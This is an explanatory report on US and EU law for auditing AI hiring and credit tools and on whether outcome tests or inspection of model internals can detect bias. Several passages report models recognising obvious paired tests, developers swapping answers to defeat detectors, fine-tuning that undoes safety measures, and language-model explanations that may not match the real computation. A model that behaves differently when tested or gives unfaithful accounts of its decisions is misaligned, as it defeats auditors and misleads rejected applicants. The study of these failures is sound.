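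Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's definition, a tool does this if its output is the only factor in the decision, is the most important factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. The résumé screener in the running example qualifies because nobody reads the résumés it rejects. If recruiters skimmed every résumé and treated the model's output as one factor among several, the employer could conclude that the law did not apply, even if the recruiters nearly always agreed with the model.

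Few employers have posted audits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer with no audit may also have no covered tool. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though according to an industry report more than 98% of those companies used hiring software. Some of that software surely falls outside the law. Nearly all the ratios in the audits that the students found were above 0.8, but the published results probably make hiring tools look better than they are, because an employer with a bad ratio has good reason to decide that its tool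 isn't covered.

The city did little to correct this at first. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale now advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them.

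### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

Colorado came close to requiring much more. Its AI Act of 2024 would have given companies a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring and lending. Companies using AI for these decisions would also have had to run risk management programmes and conduct impact assessments. The governor signed the law with doubts, and the legislature replaced it before it took effect. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists these duties among those the replacement removed, along with reporting to the state's Attorney General.

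The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, including by ranking or scoring people if the result affects the outcome. An employer whose recruiters skim every résumé would find it harder to fall outside this definition than New York's.

The new law requires documentation and notices in place of tests. A vendor must describe the tool's intended uses, the categories of data used to train it "to the extent known", its known limitations and risks, and how to monitor it. The vendor does not have to include selection rates or any other test result. A vendor that has never tested its screener for bias may have no known bias to report, so the duty gives it little reason to test. The requirement to keep records for three years may be more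 useful to auditors, because these records can include version numbers and change logs. Without them, nobody could tell which version of a model rejected a particular applicant.

Employers still have reasons to test, because Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws apply to automated decisions and complying with the new law is no defence. Courts must determine the vendor's and the employer's shares of the fault, and a contract can't shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other. But applicants can't sue under the new law itself. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation.

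Enforcement may also start late. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 Act in federal court in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to intervene. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the court ordered the Attorney General not to pursue, under either the 2024 Act or its replacement, violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for an injunction. EPIC thinks the replacement may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

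### California and Illinois

California regulates hiring software mainly through its existing discrimination law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act. Regulations in effect since October 2025 specify how the Act applies to automated decisions. Employers can't escape liability on the grounds that software made the decision, which PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes as the regulators' broader message. The regulations define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, regardless of intent. They also require employers to keep data from their automated systems for four years.

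The regulations don't require a bias test, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently it did so, what it found and how it responded. The regulations don't limit this evidence to outcome statistics. An employer could offer the results of a test of its model's internals as evidence of its efforts, and an applicant could argue that an employer who found a bias signal there and ignored it had responded badly.

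A second set of California rules, under the state's privacy law, takes effect for automated decisions on 1 January 2027. It covers only tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. People can generally opt out of such decisions unless the company offers an appeal to a human reviewer. Employers can also refuse opt-outs from a hiring tool if it works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer would be unwise to rely on this exception without first testing the tool.

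The "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 947), one of several laws the California legislature passed in 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms that Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September. The act concerns people who already have jobs, so it would not affect the résumé screener.

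Two laws that the governor signed on 9 September concern auditors themselves. SB 813 creates a voluntary system for designating organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines such an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for compliance with state law. "Internal controls" here means a company's procedures, not a model's activations. A paired test that an employer commissions voluntarily may not qualify, since no California law makes it necessary.

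AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of any law discussed here. Auditors can't evaluate a system they helped design or operate, and they can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Nobody who had material responsibility for the system at the client company in the previous 12 months can work on the audit. Reasonable payment from the client doesn't count as a conflict of interest.

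To register under AB 1405, an auditor must explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. An auditor who uses probes, simple classifiers trained to read an attribute from a model's activations, would therefore have to justify any claim that they work. The audit report must also state any important gaps in access, such as a vendor's refusal to let the auditor see the model's weights. The auditor gives this report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. It also doesn't require any company to have an audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the bills.

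An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion if it has the effect of discriminating, and requires them to tell people that they use it. The law doesn't require audits or the publication of results, but it specifically forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. An employer whose model reads whole résumés may not know whether the model does this, because résumés include applicants' addresses. The employer could remove the addresses, or test the model on pairs of résumés that differ only in zip code. A separate Illinois law requires annual audits, but StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that it covers safety at major developers of advanced AI, not employers' hiring tools.

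### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats a hiring tool more like a product that has to meet requirements before it goes on sale. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and fewer on the deployer that uses it. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore avoid the rules for a while by launching in autumn 2027, but it would probably lose the exemption before long if it kept replacing the underlying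 language model.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. New York's audits do not include this step. But if a provider develops its system without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the test data. A vendor that writes instructions for another company's language model may therefore never have to examine the text from which the model learned its associations with names.

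The provider must also write technical documentation that includes the system's general logic, main design choices, what it optimises for, and the metrics and signed test reports for accuracy and "potentially discriminatory impacts". Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 15 requires accuracy to be "appropriate" for the system's purpose.

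The Act specifies no impact ratio, required sample size or level of disparity at which a system fails. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, and Orrick says that difficulty producing these standards contributed to the delay. The transparency requirement also does not oblige a provider to understand its model's mechanisms. A description of the system's "general logic" could be one sentence explaining that a language model compares each résumé with the job advertisement.

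Providers of hiring and credit systems check their own compliance. The Act does not require an outside auditor, so it is weaker than Local Law 144 in this respect. Regulators can get the documentation on request, but the public cannot, although providers must register their systems in an EU database. Regulators can also inspect training and test data, and can obtain source code if other methods prove insufficient. The Act does not clearly state whether "source code" includes a model's weights. When a biometric system needs an outside assessment, the Act lets the assessor access the trained model and its parameters as a last resort, so its drafters evidently knew how to provide for white-box access.

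Testing for bias also requires data on who belongs to which group. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to AI models and systems more widely, provided the use is strictly necessary. A company must first consider whether synthetic or non-sensitive data would be enough, and must then restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it in good time. Orrick notes that the change creates no duty to look for bias.

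This permission could help with both internal tests and outcome tests. An auditor who trains a probe to predict ethnicity from a model's activations needs examples labeled by ethnicity. Résumés with invented names may supply enough of them, and the auditor would then struggle to show that real applicants' data were strictly necessary. Measuring actual selection rates by ethnicity does require real data, because synthetic data can't show whom the employer rejected.

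### Duties to explain individual decisions

A rejected applicant usually wants to know the reason, which a group's impact ratio doesn't provide. Some laws give the applicant a right to an explanation.

American lenders have had to explain credit denials for decades. Regulation B generally requires a creditor to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, and telling applicants that they did not reach the required score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule on disparate impact left this duty in place. Withdrawing guidance can't remove the duty because it rests on the statute and regulation.

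The commentary describes how to find the reasons in a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed, and list the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of employment and 30 for existing debts, while people who barely passed average 25 and 35. The shortfalls are 15 and 5, so length of employment is the first reason.

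A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so lenders often use methods such as Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs. They do this by averaging how much the output changes when each input is added to different combinations of the others, which only requires querying the model. The resulting reasons can depend on choices such as the comparison group, and they don't show whether an input stands in for something else. A lender might truthfully name "length of employment" even if the model had learned to treat career breaks as a proxy for sex. Regulation B also doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

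In the EU, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that this right entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. The Court suggested that the company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

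A company can produce that kind of explanation without opening the model, by changing one item in the application and running it again. This resembles a paired test on a single person. The Court also said that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A judge could therefore see material that the applicant can't, but the judgment does not require a company to create an internal analysis it has never done.

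The right can apply even if a human formally makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In the running example, no recruiter reads the rejected résumés, so the screener's rejections would very probably count as automated decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act will also give people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right will apply even if the decision is not fully automated. Because it depends on the system being classed as high-risk, it seems unlikely to have practical effect before December 2027.

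Colorado's new duty is weaker. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and explain how to request details such as the tool's name and version and the types of personal data used. The 2024 Act would have required the company to give the principal reasons for the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's replacement requires only that a human reviewer have enough information to understand the "principal factors used to generate the output". An applicant can ask for this review, but the company must provide it only where "commercially reasonable". The law expressly does not require the company to disclose source code or model weights. A lender's federal credit notice meets Colorado's notice duty if it also contains what Colorado requires.

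From January 2027, California's privacy rules go somewhat further by letting people ask how a covered tool processed their data to reach its output, though companies may withhold trade secrets.

Language models can easily produce explanations, but it is hard to know whether those explanations are true. If the employer asks the screener why it rejected Emily, the employer will probably get a fluent paragraph about her lack of sales experience. The model writes that paragraph in a separate step, so it may not match the computation that led to the rejection. An employer or lender that passed the explanation on without checking it could breach a duty to give the factors or procedure actually used. Rerunning the application with more sales experience would be a better check, and tests on the model's activations might eventually provide another.

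| Regime | Bias test required? | What the test measures | Who may test | Who sees what | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly | Impact ratios by sex, race and both combined | Independent auditor; employer or vendor may pay | Public sees a summary | Nothing required |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No | – | – | Applicant gets notice and an account of the tool's role | Reviewer needs "principal factors"; weights exempt |
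| California employment regulations | No, but testing counts as evidence | Left open | Anyone | No publication | Nothing required |
| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | No | – | – | Applicant gets notice and, on request, an explanation | Logic of the tool, except trade secrets |
| California AB 1405 (registry by 2029) | No | Compliance with other state laws | Registered, independent auditor | Client gets the report | Report must state gaps in access |
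| Illinois Human Rights Act | No | – | – | Applicant gets notice | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act (hiring and credit, from December 2027) | Yes, but with no set metric | Bias in data; discriminatory impacts | Provider itself | Deployer gets instructions; regulators get documentation | General logic and design choices |
| Regulation B | No | – | – | Applicant gets principal reasons | Factors actually used |
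| EU data protection law | No | – | – | Applicant gets an explanation on request | Procedure actually applied, in plain terms |

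## The view that testing outcomes is enough

An employer can comply with New York City's law by posting a table of ratios, without knowing how its screening software produces its results. Some legal scholars argue that courts don't need to know either, because outcomes are the right evidence of discrimination, and that evidence is easier to collect about software than about human managers.

### The human mind as a black box

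Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that testing outcomes is enough to assess disparate impact. Many scholars worry that nobody can hold a model accountable if even its developers can't explain its decisions. Kim and Eisler reply that "human cognition is the original black box". Courts could never inspect a manager's mind, so since *Griggs* they have looked at whom a practice excludes. A claimant can run a hiring model on a set of résumés, sort the results by race and measure the gap, and Kim and Eisler write that the model's "internal opacity is irrelevant to this analysis".

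Supporters of outcome testing think a model is easier to test than a manager. A model applies the same weights to every applicant, while a tired manager may reject a résumé they would have accepted that morning. A claimant can also rerun the model with one detail of a résumé changed. Because one fixed process produces every decision, nobody has to separate the effects of office culture, mood and unconscious bias.

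Language models often choose words partly at random, so the same résumé can get a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next. Kim and Eisler answer that the odds of a "yes" for each résumé stay fixed, so the rate of "yes" answers is stable across many applicants. But the odds stay fixed only while the model and its instructions stay the same. Once the vendor updates the model, the employer is no longer using the version that was tested.

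A single automated process also helps claimants sue together. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women tried to combine about 1.5 million claims over decisions that the company had left to individual managers. The Supreme Court refused because the women couldn't show that the managers had used their discretion in a common way. In May 2025, the court hearing the Workday case called Workday's recommendation system a "unified policy" and preliminarily allowed older applicants to proceed together.

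Kim and Eisler add that opacity should hurt the employer, because it will be hard to prove that a model is job-related if the employer's own engineers can't explain it. This part of the argument is weaker, because an employer can validate a screener against later sales without understanding the model. The Office of Legal Counsel's version of business necessity would make the employer's task even easier.

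Their point about less discriminatory alternatives is stronger. A developer can retrain a model on different data or without a particular input and then measure whether the gap shrinks, which a claimant can't do with a human manager. An outsider who can only query the model has fewer options, such as trying new instructions or a competitor's product.

### Why removing inputs fails

Companies accused of bias often respond that their model doesn't receive the protected characteristic. When a man reported that his credit line was twenty times his wife's, Goldman Sachs answered that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, shows why this is a poor defence. Using Boston mortgage applications, she tried to predict each applicant's age or marital status from the other information in the application.

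She measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. For age, this is the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen older applicant above a randomly chosen younger one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Her AUC was 0.84 for age (above or below the local median) and 0.9 for marital status. A lender's model could therefore use either attribute without receiving it as an input.

Removing proxies for race as well doesn't solve the problem. Gillis built a hypothetical lender's model that predicted default without using race, then removed the ten inputs most strongly correlated with race. The gap between the median predicted risks of White and non-White borrowers shrank but did not disappear, because combinations of the remaining inputs still carried information about race. She had to simulate the defaults, so the experiment shows that a gap can remain but doesn't establish how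 large it would be at a real lender.

Hiding race can widen a gap. In another of her simulations, a lender uses college attendance as a sign of ability, but colleges discriminate against minority applicants, and as a result many able minority borrowers have no degree. A model without access to race gives a missing degree the same weight for everyone. If it has access to race, it can learn that a missing degree is weaker evidence about minority borrowers, and in the simulation this brought the two groups' predicted risks closer together. A lender probably could not legally use race this way.

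Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, defend a stricter control on inputs. According to Gillis, their test splits each input into a part that predicts a legitimate target, such as repayment, and a remainder, and the lender must drop the input if the remainder correlates with a protected attribute. Gillis doubts that even traditional credit inputs would pass. She also warns that a list of approved inputs could exclude people who have no formal credit history but have always paid their rent on time.

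All this applies even more to the résumé screener, because its input is free text. An employer can delete an applicant's name but leave in a mention of the women's chess club, which also suggests the applicant's gender.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, share the doubt about blind models and also see little use in reading code. "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it", they write, and an investigator can run it again with one feature of the applicant changed. But they trace discrimination to the people who choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training data, so they would also require companies to store these components and make them available for examination. They have in mind a model trained for one purpose, such as predicting sales. An employer that rents a general language model can store its own instructions,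 but it doesn't have the training data.

Neither argument shows that examining activations is useless. Gillis objects to judging a model by its list of inputs. When nobody can determine directly whether a lender used a protected attribute, she calls comparing the treatment of similar borrowers the "second-best" way to find out. If an internal method could determine this directly, her reasoning would support using it.

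### An audit as a hypothesis test

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the computer scientists Cen and Alur (2024) turn testing by queries into a general procedure. They start with the access an auditor needs. Training data can't settle how a model behaves, because developers can train many different models on the same data. Knowing the training procedure, or the model's architecture without its weights, leaves the same uncertainty. Only the finished model provides evidence about the system that will judge applicants, so they conclude that every auditor needs at least black-box access, which they compare to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts.

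Cen and Alur want a reason before an auditor gets access to more than outcomes, and they use hypothesis testing to look for one. In a hypothesis test, the auditor chooses between two claims on limited evidence, starting from one, the null hypothesis, and rejecting it only if the evidence against it is strong. Cen and Alur liken this to a legal presumption. If the null hypothesis is that the screener complies with the law, the auditor bears the burden of proof.

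The auditor can wrongly flag a compliant screener or miss one that breaks the rule. The rate of the first error is the false positive rate, and auditors commonly accept 5%. The true positive rate, or power, is how often the test detects a screener that breaks the rule, and it depends heavily on sample size.

Suppose an auditor runs a paired test with men's and women's names. The null hypothesis is that the screener favours neither sex. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the man gets a "yes", and c the number in which only the woman does. The test ignores pairs with matching answers:

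z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose the screener does favour men, so that only the man gets a "yes" in 4% of pairs and only the woman does in 2%. Gao and colleagues found similar rates for White and Black names with GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Pairs submitted | Expected b | Expected c | z at those counts | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
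| 200 | 8 | 4 | 1.15 | 21% |
| 500 | 20 | 10 | 1.83 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 2.58 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 3.65 | 96% |

An auditor who tests only 500 pairs will miss this bias more often than not. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 1,175 pairs, or about 4,700 if the rates were 3.5% and 2.5%, a gap of one point instead of two. The pairs also need to use different résumés, because running one résumé a thousand times shows precisely how the screener treats that résumé but very little about how it treats others.

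A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the sample size. Cen and Alur point out that New York's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" without naming a null hypothesis. A significance test can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If auditors take compliance as the null hypothesis, an employer has good reason to hand over as little data as it can.

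Cen and Alur's alternative is to presume that the screener does not comply and make the vendor prove otherwise. Suppose the vendor must show that its screener favours men by no more than one percentage point. It tests 2,000 pairs, and only the man gets a "yes" in 62 of them and only the woman in 58. The gap is 0.2 points and z is 0.37, so an auditor who presumed compliance would find no evidence of bias. But the standard error is about 0.55 points, so the one-sided 95% limit on the gap is 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.55, or 1.1 points, and the vendor hasn't proved compliance. If it tested 3,000 pairs and got the same proportions, the limit would fall to about 0.9 points and the vendor would meet the standard. Under this presumption, the vendor benefits from supplying more evidence.

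Under the same framework, an auditor needs more access to the model when queries alone can't bring the error rates down to an acceptable level. Cen and Alur doubt that New York's audits need more than black-box access, because the law concerns rates of selection. They think an audit of whether a company has removed someone's data from a model might need more. In the paired test above, an auditor could reasonably ask for the probability behind each answer. The screener gives both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs, but the probabilities might differ slightly in every one of those pairs.

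### Secrecy and comparison

Vendors guard their weights and training methods as trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't have them. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable of these secrets. A paired test doesn't require a vendor to disclose any of them, so an employer can run one on a rented model without seeing its weights. Kim and Eisler would give regulators a right to see aggregate results by group, but not source code or trade secrets. A vendor would have less reason to fight a demand for those results in court than a demand for its weights.

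Cen and Alur also value black-box tests because an auditor can reuse them. The auditor can run the same pairs of résumés through any product that takes in a résumé and returns an answer, so an employer can compare vendors before signing a contract. Gillis and Spiess (2019) similarly argue in *Big Data and Discrimination* that a regulator could test lenders' pricing rules before any borrower is charged. In her later article, Gillis proposes that the regulator apply each rule to a file of hypothetical borrowers. The regulator could keep the file secret so that lenders couldn't tune their models to it.

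Outcome tests also produce selection rates and significance levels, which American courts have used in discrimination cases since the 1970s. Regulators have also reached settlements over disparities in outcomes. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the student lender Earnest agreed to a $2.5 million settlement with Massachusetts in July 2025. The state alleged that Earnest's model was more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic borrowers or offer them worse terms, and faulted the company for not testing for disparate impact.

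The civil rights coalition also describes a case in which a search for proxies would have missed the problem. An independent monitor examined a model used by Upstart, another lender, and found that it used no proxies for race but approved Black applicants at lower rates. The monitor identified changes that would reduce the disparity. Upstart refused to make them because they would reduce accuracy, though the monitor considered the loss too small to matter.

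### What outcome tests leave out

An outcome test covers only the résumés it includes. Suppose a screener marks down résumés containing a phrase that appears in one résumé in a thousand. A random sample of 1,175 résumés has a 31% chance of not containing the phrase, and one or two examples would barely change the total. Supporters of white-box access argue that inspecting the screener's internals would expose such faults more reliably. Cen and Alur suggest that the auditor choose each new query based on earlier answers, which makes a test more powerful for the same number of queries. This approach helps most once the auditor has noticed something odd.

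Auditors also usually make more than one comparison. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, a perfectly fair screener has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the 20, but the paired test above would then need about 2,240 pairs for each comparison instead of 1,175.

Black-box results are sure to match how a system would behave in practice only if the vendor gives the auditor the same model that it sells, and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran's models could usually identify an obvious paired test when asked its purpose. Cen and Alur say that the match is certain, but they leave protection against manipulation to future work.

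Many applicants don't report their race or sex, and New York's rules forbid auditors to infer it, so auditors leave these applicants out when they calculate selection rates. Paired tests don't have this problem because the tester chooses the names.

Rejected applicants know even less, since each sees only one decision and may not know that a model was involved. Kim and Eisler concede that few have won cases against algorithms, because "plaintiffs cannot challenge what they cannot see", and therefore want courts to let testers sue. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a tester who had received false information about available housing to sue under the Fair Housing Act, even if she had no intention of renting. Kim and Eisler would extend this to people who submit made-up applications to a hiring model. But detecting the two-point gap above would take about 2,350 applications,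 and an employer might well notice them.

They would also require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report outcomes by group, much as many employers already report the race and sex of their workforce. These reports would help more than testers could, because they would cover every applicant. But federal agencies that have abandoned disparate impact are unlikely to demand them, so the states would probably have to.

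The hardest objection is that a gap in outcomes doesn't show what caused it. Kim and Eisler answer that a claimant has to show that a practice causes a disparity, but not how it works internally. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Essop*. American courts may still want to know whether the gap comes from the screener or from differences between the men and women who applied. Gillis would answer by comparing people who are "similarly situated", meaning alike in every respect that may legitimately affect the decision.

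Suppose the screener accepts 28% of applicants with unbroken employment and 8% of those with a career break, whatever their sex. If 15% of the men and 50% of the women have had a break, it accepts 25% of men and 18% of women. Comparing only people with the same employment history removes this gap of seven percentage points. But if career breaks aren't a legitimate reason to reject someone, the gap remains. Gillis acknowledges that deciding who counts as similar is a normative question. Auditors couldn't settle that question by examining the model's weights either.

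Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal what a developer intended and don't necessarily show a company how to fix a fault. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights suggests that claimants use outcomes to start a case. A disparate impact claim can give them access to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. If that evidence shows that the model classifies people by a protected attribute, they can add a claim of disparate treatment. It is less certain that a court would order a vendor to hand over its weights along with its documents.

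## The view that auditors must look inside the model

Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, even if customers will only query the system. Much of their evidence comes from security research, in which testers try to make a model misclassify an image or produce dangerous text. Some of this evidence applies to discrimination audits better than the rest.

### What queries can miss

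A language model accepts far more possible résumés than anyone could submit, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Suppose again that the screener marks down a phrase found in one résumé in a thousand. An auditor who has the model's weights can search for the inputs that lower the score most, rather than wait for that phrase to turn up in a sample. The search uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each input number would raise or lower the score. In image recognition this works far better than unguided search. Text is harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount, so some researchers search among the model's activations instead. A discrimination auditor could similarly change the model's representation of an applicant's sex, without listing every word that might reveal it.

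Queries can also show that a screener favours men without showing why. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that evaluations in general detect failures but can't explain their origins. After *Essop*, a British claimant doesn't need to explain why the disparity arises. An American claimant, however, normally has to identify a specific practice, and a commercial screener may combine several, such as a filter for driving licences, a language model and a ranking rule. Someone who can only query the finished product can't test these parts separately. But better tools could also hurt claimants. If auditors learn to analyse the elements of a model individually, an employer can argue that they are "capable of separation", and the claimant would then have to show which one caused the disparity.

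The vendor needs to know the cause too. If it has only a list of bad decisions, its main option is to train the model on corrected versions of them. Casper and colleagues warn that this can leave the underlying fault in place.

A model may also pass a test and then show bias under different conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding a real company's name, location and culture statement to the prompt raised one model's racial gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates, although the prompt told it not to discriminate. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of the job advertisement also strongly affects bias. Retraining is another risk, as Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a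 few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Those studies concerned dangerous content, so it is only an inference that a correction for hiring bias would fail in the same way.

People who favour outcome tests can reply that the employer should retest after every change, which costs little. Retesting works if the employer knows something has changed and can anticipate the new conditions, but a vendor may update its model without telling anyone.

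The case for internal access is strongest when the vendor is dishonest. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without changing anything else. Goyal and colleagues tested a detector against a developer who swapped answers. When given only "yes" or "no", the detector had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Faking several layers of activations that match the question would be harder than changing an answer. Even with full access, however, the average AUC was only about 0.69.

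Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) go further in *Interpretability as Alignment*, a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs. They want developers to build models with "audit hooks", permanent logs that link each decision to the computations behind it, so that certifiers, insurers and buyers can check for themselves what caused a decision. They concede that today's methods take a lot of expert labour and don't yet scale to the largest models.

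Vendors object that access to weights would expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that other industries routinely handle this risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements. An AI auditor could work on the developer's premises, or write tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. But a screening vendor often rents its language model from another company and doesn't have the weights either. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need weights and activations, which in practice restricts them to models whose developers publish the weights. To audit a screener built on any other model, the auditor would need the cooperation of a developer that has no contract with the employer.

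### Input influence

The simplest method needs no internal access, but the later ones build on its logic. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, imagine a moving company whose hiring model receives each applicant's sex, ability to lift heavy weights and a few other facts. Men can lift more on average and the model hires more of them, so both sex and lifting ability correlate with the decisions. To find out which one the model uses, the auditor replaces that input with a value drawn at random from the applicant pool, leaves the other inputs alone and measures the change:

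influence of input i = Q(real applicants) − Q(applicants with input i replaced at random)

Q is whatever quantity the auditor cares about, such as the share of women hired or the gap between men's and women's selection rates.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, 60% of the men and 20% of the women can lift the weights, and the model hires exactly those who can. Replacing each applicant's sex changes no hiring decisions, so the influence of sex is zero. Replacing lifting ability gives everyone the pool's average chance of being hired, which is 40%. The gap between men's and women's hiring rates then falls from 40 percentage points to zero, so the influence of lifting ability on the gap is 40 points.

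A positive result shows that the model's use of that input changes the decisions or, as here, produces the gap. It doesn't show that the company did anything wrong, because a moving company can probably justify a lifting requirement. The method also requires inputs that the auditor can replace one at a time. A résumé has no single field for sex, which the model may infer from a name, a club or a college.

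### The definition of proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, extend the idea from a program's inputs to the quantities it computes along the way. By their definition, which they first applied to privacy in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a program makes proxy use of a protected attribute if some intermediate quantity is both associated with the attribute and influential on the decision. They measure the association between a quantity X and an attribute Z as:

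d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once someone knows Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. To measure influence, the auditor replaces an applicant's value of X with that of another applicant chosen at random, keeps everything else the same, and calculates how often the decision changes. The auditor chooses a threshold for each measure, and a quantity counts as proxy use if it reaches both thresholds.

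A simplified version of one of their examples shows why both parts matter. Half of a bank's applicants are White and half are Black, the two groups live in different postcodes, and half of each group is keen to borrow. The bank approves the keen applicants from White postcodes. From Black postcodes, it approves only the applicants who aren't keen, because they are less likely to take the loan. It approves 50% of each group, so the association between race and the decision is zero. But the program first works out whether the postcode is White. The result matches race exactly, so d = 1, and swapping in another applicant's value changes the decision half the time, so the influence is 0.5.

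An auditor who sees only the bank's decisions could still catch this by comparing keen applicants, because the bank approves all the White ones and none of the Black ones. But the auditor would have to think to look at keenness, whereas reading the program shows the postcode rule directly.

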